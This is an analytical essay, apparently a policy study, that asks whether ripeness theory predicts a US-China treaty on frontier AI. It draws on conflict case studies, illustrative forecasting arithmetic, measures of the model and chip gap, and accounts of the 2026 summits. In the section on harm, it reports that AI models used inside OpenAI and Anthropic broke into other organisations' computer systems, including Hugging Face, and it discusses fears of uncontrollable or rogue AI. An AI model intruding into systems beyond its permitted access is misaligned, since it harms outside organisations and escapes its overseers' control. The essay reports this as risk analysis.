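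After Vietnam withdrew its last troops from Cambodia in September 1989, neither side there could defeat the other. Amer calls this a stalemate, but not a hurting one, because neither side faced outright defeat or found the situation unbearable. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council agreed on a framework for peace in August 1990. The Cambodian parties accepted it as a basis for a settlement, but by the end of the year they were deadlocked over the details. They suddenly settled the main disputes between June and September 1991 and signed a peace agreement in Paris that October.

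By then China and Vietnam were repairing relations, and each had less reason to keep paying for a war in Cambodia. Amer thinks the Cambodian parties may have feared losing this support and seen a hurting stalemate coming. He says the theory may have some explanatory value at this level, but warns that he is guessing at what the parties perceived. He finds none at the other two levels, where the outside powers compromised because their interests had shifted and they wanted better relations with one another. He concludes that the case does not establish any overall explanatory value for the theory.

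Amer sets a demanding standard for pain. In a passage that he quotes, Zartman asks only that each party "begin to feel uncomfortable" in a damaging dead end. The peace researcher Peter Wallensteen, whom Amer also cites, found the Cambodian stalemate "uncomfortable" but no threat to either side's survival. By Zartman's wording, the conflict may therefore have reached a hurting stalemate by late 1989, almost two years before the breakthrough. That would be consistent with a hurting stalemate being a necessary condition, but it would not explain why the breakthrough came when it did. A researcher can make Cambodia fit the theory or contradict it by choosing how much discomfort counts as pain, and someone assessing the AI race could do the same.

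The great powers' behaviour more directly challenges the idea that an AI treaty has to wait until governments are suffering. If Amer is right, rival governments reached an important agreement because they had come to want better relations. But they were settling somebody else's war, and the agreement required them to give up little. A treaty on frontier AI would restrict its signatories' own companies and perhaps their own armed forces.

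### Judging perceptions from outside

Even well-informed diplomats disagree about whether a moment is ripe. In June 1991, as Yugoslavia was breaking up, the American secretary of state, James Baker, met its leaders in Belgrade. He reported to President Bush that day that there would be no serious dialogue until all the parties had "a greater sense of urgency and danger". Holbrooke, the American negotiator in Bosnia, later called this "a crucial misreading". An analyst who relies on public statements would usually have less information than Baker did.

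Perceptions can also change while the facts stay the same. In a study of the negotiations that turned Rhodesia into Zimbabwe, Stedman found that a new leader may recognise a stalemate that the previous one did not. He also noted that the catastrophe a leader fears may be losing power to a rival at home, and that a party may negotiate because it expects to win that way. A forecaster might therefore learn more from a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing than from another year of the same AI race.

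The two conditions for ripeness may work against each other. Görzig and Hofmann (2016), in *The Hurting Way Out*, argue that a party usually consists of competing factions, which do not all feel a stalemate at the same time. A generous offer makes this worse, because factions outside the talks conclude that the opponent is weakening and that more is available, and they do not want their rivals to get the credit for peace. Görzig and Hofmann use this to explain why Hamas, which was excluded, obstructed a far-reaching offer that Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, made to the Palestinian leadership in 2008.

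They argue that a meagre offer unites the factions and makes it more likely that all of them feel the stalemate. Their other main example partly undercuts this. After the American-backed "Road Map" of 2003 failed to produce an acceptable Israeli offer, the Palestinian factions united in support of a return to fighting. Both examples come from a single conflict. Still, the argument is a reason not to treat pain and a way out as separate signs that add up. For example, an attractive American proposal on AI might convince Chinese officials who oppose a treaty that Washington was desperate for one.

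### When pain makes a party more stubborn

Iran's response to American pressure during the hostage crisis suggests that pain does not always make governments more willing to talk, so observers may be wrong to treat more pain as a better sign for talks. Zartman gives the 1991 Gulf War as another example. Each increase in pressure gave Iraq a further reason to resist, because holding out against a stronger enemy was itself a kind of victory. In his view, any chance of a negotiated outcome came early in the crisis, before the pressure had built up.

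Zartman thinks this reaction is strongest in people he calls "true believers", who see suffering as proof that their cause is just. They may relax when the pain eases or when the opponent admits to being wrong. North Korea, for example, seized the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968 and released its crew after the United States made a show of contrition. Zartman does not recommend contrition as a general policy. He expects true believers to negotiate eventually, since they "must eat too", but to take longer than others.

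His account of which cultures produce true believers is weak. He admits that such cultures can be identified only by the behaviour the account is supposed to explain. His examples also have other explanations. Iran may have released the hostages because they had become less valuable to it after the parliamentary election of 1980, and the United States was not interested in negotiating with Iraq. Any government can also be stubborn for a more ordinary reason, which is that leaders who have sacrificed a great deal for a cause may treat the sacrifice as an investment they cannot abandon.

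Zartman does not think this refutes the theory, since a necessary condition for talks need not always produce them, but it does make the theory less useful for prediction. The same increase in pressure can make one government more willing to negotiate and another less willing, and he has no rule for telling them apart beforehand. If Beijing regards American restrictions as an attempt to keep China down, more pressure from Washington might harden its position, even if Chinese officials are increasingly worried about AI.

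### Talks that are not meant to succeed

*Words of War*, Min's study of interstate wars over the last two centuries, gives reasons for caution about judging ripeness by whether governments have started talking instead of by their perceptions. Like Zartman, Min separates serious negotiations from tactical ones, calling them sincere and insincere. He explains the choice between them by how much outsiders press the parties to talk and by what the fighting reveals about who is likely to win. To study the effect of outside pressure, he compares wars before and after 1945, when new international institutions began to promote peace.

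Strong outside pressure makes negotiations more likely. In remarks that UCLA reported, Min said that governments under such pressure will talk "regardless of what's going on in the battlefield". But when the fighting reveals little about who will win, these negotiations are most likely to be insincere, and they may prolong the war.

In Pruitt's readiness theory, outsiders can push pessimistic parties into talks, but Min's findings suggest that many such talks will be insincere. Both accounts can be right if pressure makes leaders bargain sincerely only after they have learned something from the conflict. In a hurting stalemate, both sides have learned that they cannot win, but after inconclusive fighting each may still hope to.

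The dialogue on AI that the United States and China agreed to at their September 2026 summit is weak evidence that a treaty is coming, because either government might take part to reassure its public or its allies while its companies continue as before. It would be stronger evidence if a government gave up something valuable before the talks required it, since a government that was only stalling would have less reason to do so.

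### Putting numbers on a necessary condition

A forecaster first needs an exact question. A "deal on AI" between the United States and China next year could mean another dialogue or inspections of data centres, and these have very different probabilities. Suppose the question is whether the two countries will sign a binding agreement next year that limits the training of frontier AI. All the figures that follow are invented.

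Suppose a treaty of this sort would be signed in 50 out of 1,000 comparable years, a base rate of 5%. Suppose also that signs of ripeness, such as leaders saying that neither side can win and that the other seems willing to deal, appear in 90% of the treaty years and 30% of the others. The signs then appear in 45 of the 50 treaty years and 285 of the other 950, or 330 years in all. The chance of a treaty in a year with these signs is therefore 45 out of 330, or about 14%.

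There are no signs in the other 670 years, and only 5 of those are treaty years, so the chance of a treaty when the forecaster sees no signs is 5 in 670, or about 0.7%. Seeing the signs makes a treaty almost three times as likely as before, but it still probably will not happen. If the signs are absent, a treaty is only about one-seventh as likely as before. Their absence is the stronger evidence because the signs are nearly necessary for a treaty but far from sufficient. If they appeared in every treaty year, their absence would rule a treaty out.

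The result depends on figures nobody has measured, and the criticisms of the theory suggest which way they could be wrong. If leaders hide their doubts, an observer may notice the signs in only 60% of treaty years. If pain often hardens resistance, or if rivals can stay in an uncomfortable deadlock for a long time, the signs may also appear in 60% of years without a treaty.

| Signs seen in treaty years | Signs seen in other years | Chance of a treaty if the signs appear | Chance of a treaty if they do not |
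|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 60% | 7% | 1.3% |

In the second row, poor observation raises the estimate for a year without signs from 0.7% to 2.9%, which removes most of the theory's advantage in ruling treaties out. In the third row, seeing the signs barely changes the original 5%. Case studies of successful negotiations can help to estimate the first column. Estimating the second requires counting ordinary years in which nobody negotiated, and ripeness researchers have studied those years much less.

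The forecast also depends on the period chosen. If the signs lasted for five years and the chance of a treaty stayed at 14% in each, the chance over the whole period would be 1 − 0.86^5, or about 53%. With no signs throughout, it would be under 4%. But a constant yearly chance is a generous assumption. According to Zartman, an opportunity that nobody takes often disappears sooner, because the parties lose faith in negotiation or start hoping for victory again. If they have grown used to the deadlock, a treaty is probably less likely in its fourth year than in its first.

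The signs also relate to the start of serious talks, but the question was about a signed treaty. Suppose the signs raise the chance of serious talks within a year to 40%, and a third of such talks produce a treaty within that year. The chance of a treaty is then about 13%, so a forecast of 40% would be three times too high.

### From wars to a technology race

All of these tests concern armed conflicts, where researchers could measure casualties, front lines and failed offensives. None of these has an obvious counterpart in a competition between laboratories. Forecasters also cannot use the base rate from wars. Min notes that two-thirds of interstate conflicts over the last two centuries ended in a negotiated agreement, but every war ends eventually, while two governments can compete over a technology indefinitely without signing anything. Arms control treaties and other limits on technology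 would be a closer comparison, although there are few of them and they differ widely.

Zartman's definition does not require violence. He allows that parties can perceive a hurting stalemate early, when a conflict has done little harm, and he thinks this would be the best time to settle it. But he knew of few if any studies of early settlements. The evidence he had suggested that parties to minor conflicts can often start solving the problem early, but the rivalry over frontier AI is not a minor conflict. If Washington and Beijing recognised a stalemate as late as the parties to major conflicts usually do, they would begin serious talks only after AI had done them great harm, but supporters of a treaty want it in place before then.

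## Is frontier AI competition a stalemate at all?

A stalemate exists only if neither side still expects to win by escalating. The competition over frontier AI could therefore frighten both governments and cost them a great deal of money without being a stalemate. In AI, escalating could mean buying more chips, training a larger model, copying a rival's work or cutting off its supply of chips.

The United States and China are in one contest and AI companies are in another, so one could be deadlocked while the other is still open. Washington wants American models to stay ahead of Chinese ones and cares less whether the best one comes from OpenAI or Google, but that matters a great deal to the two companies.

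### The gap between American and Chinese models

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for each model. As of about the end of 2025, every leading model on this scale since 2023 had come from the United States, and Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, would add about two months to this gap, because American companies often delay releasing their best models and Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

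Measurements from 2026 conflict on whether the gap between American and Chinese models is widening. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed a fairly constant gap.

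Chinese models seemed to be catching up in cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a longer simulated attack on a company's network. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched American models released four months earlier. On the simulated attack, it matched models released almost seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, and does not claim that Chinese models will repeat the large jumps that two American models made in April 2026.

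A test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 soon afterwards suggested that they had not yet done so. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 flaws in browser software, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so about 20 times. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scores about as well on cyber tests as the best closed models (those with private parameters) did six to seven months earlier.

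Other analysts describe the gap between US and Chinese AI as tiny. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index calls the gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes a similar finding from Bloomberg Intelligence, based on a test in which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model scored 83.4.

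A difference of a few per cent in scores can also mean a lead of many months. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on Epoch AI's scale, while the best Chinese model in the same table scored 145.3. That is only 6% lower, but OpenAI had passed 145.3 in April, seven months earlier. Tests on which all the best models do well also leave little room for one to score much higher than the others.

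As of late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* notes that a recent change in method had hurt the Chinese scores. It also reports that the gap might grow to nine months, but this projection is less reliable because the article treats Epoch AI's cyber result as a measure of general ability. Most estimates put Chinese models four to nine months behind, but they do not establish whether the gap is growing.

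### Chips and computing power

The gap in computing power is much larger. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk. On past trends, this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to the average Epoch AI measured, although evidence on distillation is scarce.

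A sixteenfold ratio is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount to the lead, it adds a little over three months (13 ÷ 4). Halving China's computing power would then lengthen the American lead by about three months. Large changes in the supply of chips therefore produce fairly modest changes in the lead, at least while past trends hold.

China's own chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. According to an analysis of company plans cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI reports that American controls on chipmaking equipment make it more costly for China to produce chips in bulk, and that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues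 that electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips. There is also a gap in spending. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

### Turnover among companies

No company has held the top position for long. On Epoch AI's scale, OpenAI's o3 led from April 2025, xAI's Grok 4 from July, OpenAI's GPT-5 from August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November. Some of these leads were within the margin of error. Chinese companies' positions change quickly too. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

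The lead changed hands each time because a company escalated by releasing a stronger model, which put it ahead for a few months. Such short leads might discourage a company that hoped to win for good. In a deadlock, though, the companies would keep spending without changing the ranking. A company that has just fallen to third place has seen that its next model might put it first, so it has little reason to think it is stuck.

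### Why a steady gap is not a stalemate

Both sides in frontier AI keep advancing, while the gap between them stays at roughly seven months. At Cuito Cuanavale in Angola, by contrast, both armies attacked and neither got anywhere. A steady gap in AI doesn't mean that either side is stuck.

The same steady gap can also encourage both governments to keep competing. An American official may see that the United States has kept its lead despite every Chinese effort to close the gap. A Chinese official may see that China has stayed only about seven months behind on average with about a sixteenth of the computing power, and expect it to catch up once it has more chips. Both would conclude that further effort is worthwhile, so they would not be in a stalemate, which requires both sides to believe the opposite.

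Both countries still have things to try. China is still short of chips, and the United States has not stopped distillation. Anthropic claims, according to ChinaTalk, that its new safeguards have reduced the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. If those safeguards held, the American lead would be about thirteen months instead of six or seven, based on IFP's figures. As long as American officials believe such gains are available, the contest does not meet the definition of a stalemate on their side, whatever Chinese officials think.

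### The case for a decisive lead

Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028 if they tighten chip controls, disrupt distillation and speed up AI adoption in their own economies. A company with more computing power can run more experiments and so discover more efficient methods, which make its computing power more productive. Anthropic expects this advantage to compound as AI systems do more of the research. It has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with the Chinese companies that it wants the government to restrict.

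The argument gives the leader a reason to keep going, but the victory it offers is vague. Anthropic itself objects to the word "race" because there is no finish line, and expects a lasting contest for advantage. American models have been ahead since 2023, but this has not given Washington a way to stop China's progress. A seven-month lead is not decisive, and no one has shown that a two-year lead would be.

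Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies implied that a larger lead was always better. A government with no target lead cannot tell when it has won, so it has no obvious point at which to stop. It may not recognise a stalemate either, because it can treat any disappointing result as a reason to seek a larger lead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, took the small lead as a reason to hurry. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes him saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

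### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they are not allowed to buy. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

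This unit is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rates about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings. The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later begins to provide that much computing power to a Chinese customer.

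According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. A government would have little reason to write such a rule if it thought further restrictions could not improve its position. The Commerce Department issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping, so it may also have been meant as leverage. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) adds evidence that the administration sometimes holds back, reporting Trump's suggestion that his commerce secretary might have delayed earlier restrictions on one company to avoid a "blow up" with China.

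China is trying to escape the restrictions by making its own chips. Anthropic puts Beijing's spending on AI and semiconductors at tens of billions of dollars, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. This is weaker evidence that China expects to win, since a government that only wanted to avoid defeat would also want chips that Washington could not cut off. But it suggests that Beijing has not accepted its present position as the best it can get.

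The chip rule could become the kind of failed escalation that Zartman and de Soto regard as the best evidence of a stalemate. If Chinese models were still only half a year behind in 2028, American officials would have reason to doubt that restrictions could win the contest. The first reports are more encouraging for Washington. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reports that Zhipu has allegedly postponed releases for lack of chips and that Asian data centres have spare computing power. Early success of this kind makes a stalemate less likely because it gives American officials a reason to try more restrictions.

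### Racing that defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that winning the race would not be worth it. They start from an assumption that many supporters of racing share, that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The larger that advantage, the stronger the reason to race, but also the more dangerous the race becomes. A rival about to lose would have a strong reason to start a war first, companies in a hurry would be more likely to lose control of what they built, and the winning government might gain enough power to endanger democracy at home.

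Leaders who accepted this would no longer think they could escalate to a victory worth having, which is close to what Zartman means by a stalemate. But the stalemate would begin only when leaders in both countries accepted this. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and a government that saw a larger lead as a danger to itself would have little reason to adopt the chip rule.

Anthropic agrees that a close race would push companies and governments to neglect safety, but concludes that America should get further ahead. The disagreement depends partly on whether a leader would use a comfortable lead to slow down. Qian's conversations in Washington give reason to doubt that it would. If no lead ever feels large enough, the leader keeps racing, and the follower has more and more to fear from losing.

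### Deterrence by sabotage

A more literal stalemate would exist if each country could stop the other from winning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, a rival would sabotage its project. The rival might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, then move to open attacks and finally bomb data centres. Knowing this, no state would try to dominate. The paper argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position. If so, the first half of Zartman's hurting stalemate is already in place.

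Several critics doubt the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, including Peter Wildeford in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) and the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A decisive advance in AI might be a change in software that no satellite can see, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. There is no agreed point at which a large training run becomes a bid for dominance. Sabotage might also delay a project by only a few months, since the targeted company could start again elsewhere.

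Timing is also a problem. A state that has suffered a nuclear attack can still retaliate, so it can wait. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a worried government would have to strike first, on uncertain intelligence, and might start the war that the threat of sabotage was supposed to prevent. Better inspection would reduce the uncertainty by showing each side what the other was building, but it would also show a saboteur what to target.

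The two governments' conduct does not look much like deterrence. Under deterrence, a country punishes a rival only for crossing a line, but the chip rule restricts Chinese companies whatever they plan to do with the computing power. In September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation, The Korea Times reports. If the accusation is true, the developers were trying to catch up with American models, not disable them. The cyber tests also suggest that publicly known American models are better at attacking networks than Chinese ones. Beijing could use spies or missiles instead, but an American official who expected to win a contest of sabotage would not feel deadlocked.

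### A stag hunt, or a market

Some people think that neither government really wants to race and that each does so only because it expects the other to. The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau described hunters who can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, though each is tempted to run after a hare. Here holding back together is the stag, and racing is the hare. With invented payoffs, and A's payoff first, the choice looks like this:

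| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, A does best by holding back if B does too, because even the winner of a race would rather that nobody had raced. If B races, A does better by racing. If A thinks there is a chance *p* that B will hold back, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is more than one half. Katzke and Futerman similarly describe the contest as a trust dilemma.

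In a stag hunt, governments can stop racing without first being stuck or hurt by the race. Each needs good enough evidence that the other will hold back, so inspections would help more than pressure would. The September 2026 dialogue fits this model a little, but it includes no verification. The chip rule fits less well, although a government that wanted joint restraint but did not trust China might restrict chips as insurance. The race is a stag hunt only if American leaders would no longer want to get ahead once they were sure that China had stopped. Their public aim of "winning" suggests that many of them still would.

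For the companies, the competition is more like a market than a race or a hunt. Several can make money at once, and customers do not always need the most capable model. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro also got less far. According to The Decoder, the American coding company Cursor built its own model on top of a Chinese one, which made it much cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has nevertheless written that being smarter still seems to matter most.

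Competition can hurt companies without producing a stalemate. Mint reports that China has more than 1,100 language models and a price war, and that a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst thinks the industry might stay unprofitable until 2030. Companies usually get out of such a situation by merging, going bankrupt or switching to other products. They have little need to negotiate a truce, and competition law would probably forbid many of the truces they might want. Ripeness theory is therefore more useful for understanding the contest between the two governments, because neither can leave the market or buy the other.

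### Would AI research by AI make a small lead decisive?

The strongest reason to expect a winner is that AI systems may soon do much of the work of improving AI. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all claimed that their models already speed up their research. The think tank CNAS (2026) warned in June that a critical threshold was approaching, and noted MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model had helped with its own training. If both countries are close to the threshold, a seven-month lead could matter more than it has so far.

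Suppose that the United States and China each gain one unit of AI capability a month and that China is seven months behind. Once a country reaches a certain level of capability, AI systems that do research triple its pace. The United States reaches that level first and gains 21 units, instead of 7, in the seven months before China does. Both countries then gain three units a month, and China is still seven months behind, but the gap in capability has tripled from 7 units to 21.

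In this example the lead never becomes permanent. It would be decisive only if 21 units let the leader stop the follower, for example by disabling its data centres, and nobody knows how large a gap that would take. If having fewer chips to run AI researchers and their experiments meant that China's pace only doubled, it would fall another unit behind every month. Anthropic expects roughly this, though it asserts the effect without measuring it. Imitation would help China, but less so if American companies kept their best models for their own use.

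Governments may act on the threshold well before anyone knows whether it exists. If American and Chinese officials both expect the United States to cross it first, the Americans have a reason to put off concessions for another year and the Chinese have a reason to fear the date. For Beijing, that date could resemble the precipice that Zartman thinks pushes parties into talks. But he requires both sides to see themselves as stuck, and American officials would not see themselves that way if they expected to gain by waiting.

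## Does the competition hurt, and do the parties see a way out?

Zartman's theory depends on what American and Chinese leaders believe about the race, whereas model scores and chip counts indicate only what they could reasonably believe. He would therefore look for expressions of pain, deadlock, an inability to bear further escalation, and a possible way out. It also matters who expresses these views, because an AI researcher's fear is evidence that something may be wrong, but researchers cannot sign a treaty or make a country comply with one.

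President Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November 2026, and each meeting produced something on AI, so there is plenty of evidence. But most of it is public statements, and Zartman and de Soto warn that leaders may deny in public what they admit in private.

### Harm suffered and harm feared

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models they were using internally had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called one of these incidents, an attack on the company Hugging Face, by far the most vivid evidence yet of what a loss of control might involve. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, quotes her and treats the incidents as a reason for the US and Chinese governments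 to talk urgently.

The organisations that the models attacked suffered most of this harm, and the two companies lost some training time while they improved their safeguards. Neither government lost much, and the incidents did not hurt any group that matters as much to Trump or Xi as white soldiers did to South Africa's rulers.

The race also causes political problems that the governments do feel. American export controls have left Chinese companies short of chips. In the United States, voters from both parties showed in the November midterm elections that they opposed unlimited growth in data centres, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). WGCU adds that growing technology outages led Trump to replace his cyber director, but does not attribute the outages to AI. A government can respond to such problems without negotiating with its rival,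 by building data centres elsewhere or buying better security.

The harm people fear is far greater, and includes models nobody can control, cyberattacks on essential services, and new weapons in the hands of small groups. It would fall on people in both countries and in many others whose governments have no part in the talks. The Center for American Progress argues that China's Communist Party has its own reason to worry, because a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the party's rule. The think tank guesses that the party trusts itself to control Chinese companies and worries more about an American company releasing a model in a hurry. If so, Beijing faces a danger it can't remove by regulating its own companies, and an agreement with Washington should appeal to it.

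Fear alone brought South Africa's white government and the ANC to negotiate, but each believed that it needed the other to avoid disaster. American officials are more inclined to see China as the danger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models, and that the best defence was to keep American laboratories at the frontier (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The July incidents, which involved American models, contradict his first claim. His second shows how pain can make a party more stubborn, since he would presumably want to race harder if attacks with Chinese models became worse.

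China's clearest source of pain is the chip shortage caused by US export controls, which is an even worse reason to limit AI. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". A Chinese government that negotiated for this reason would ask for more chips, which would speed up Chinese AI. It may not negotiate at all, because Chinese companies are trying to develop their own chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, this is why they have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that they can buy with a licence, though Bessent thinks they are many years behind.

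### Calls to slow down

The people who build the systems have said most plainly that the race has gone wrong. By September more than 1,300 of them had signed the July open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the American government to support international efforts to control the speed of automated AI development but does not specify how. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in favour of coordinating to slow down when safety measures need time. Amodei's September essay also called for a slower pace.

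These statements come close to describing a stalemate. The companies say they would like to slow down, but they don't believe either can do so alone. They also see a way out, in which everyone slows down together under rules that others can check. If OpenAI and Anthropic were two countries at war, Zartman would see several of the signs he looks for. But a company gives up very little by endorsing a letter, and neither company can restrict a Chinese developer or sign a treaty.

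Bessent can at least negotiate one, and on 8 September he rejected a pause at a public event. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, he was denying that there is a way out, because he thought the other side was unwilling. He didn't say whether he would accept a pause that China joined. The Center for American Progress considered both that Chinese cooperation might change his mind and that nothing would.

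His remarks in November make the second more likely. CNBC asked him how the United States could cooperate with China on military AI and still win the race. He replied that these were very different matters, and that "we must stay ahead". Trump told reporters on the same day that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI). A president who believes this has a reason to keep going even if China offers to slow down, because slowing down too would mean giving up a victory he expects.

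Beijing has given advocates of a slowdown little encouragement either. Around the beginning of September, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post attacking Anthropic, which many observers took to contain China's conditions for talks. The first condition was a distinction between real security threats and technological competition. The second was that the United States show that its rules bind American companies, through disclosure and outside audits, before it asks China to restrict models. A proposal to slow all frontier development would have trouble meeting the first condition, because the country that is behind can easily see it as an attempt to keep that country behind. Beijing already sees the chip controls this way.

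The Chinese position is more compatible with narrower limits. The Center for American Progress also mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. At the September and November summits, Xi reportedly called for AI to remain under human control, which is consistent with narrower limits because a country could attempt it without slowing AI development.

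The think tank argues that the United States has already met most of the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028, and the federal government now has something close to a licensing system for new models. But the administration has kept its rules secret. Chinese officials can see that Washington delayed some American models, but not what the companies had to do to get them released, so the system gives them less reason to trust American intentions than a public one would.

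### From Beijing to Miami

The talks between the two governments began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May. NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, a newsletter issue from July, lists a formal dialogue on AI safety among the results, though the two sides had committed to little beyond talking. Its author understood that the talks would focus for the time being on cybersecurity, because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

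In the summer, the United States suggested that companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-assisted cyberattacks. By the weekend before the Washington summit in September, Bessent was proposing to Vice Premier He Lifeng that the governments alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November.

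Neither measure requires anyone to do much. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it is unclear which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each government would have to tell the other. A government could therefore stay silent about an embarrassing incident without breaking the agreement. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, also wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

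Trump's summary of China's position on AI was at best incomplete. On the morning of 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Later that day Xi told him that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) took as a sign that Xi was somewhat open to setting boundaries.

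They also differed on what to call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders would call it "super intelligence", but two months later Chinese state media still reported Xi using the term "artificial intelligence".

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge, and to try to prevent misunderstandings (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Testing could matter later, because any limit based on what models can do needs tests that both governments accept. Bessent presented the exchange as a way of managing risk between competitors, with "no illusions" about their differences.

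Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip rule. According to Bessent, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". WGCU notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

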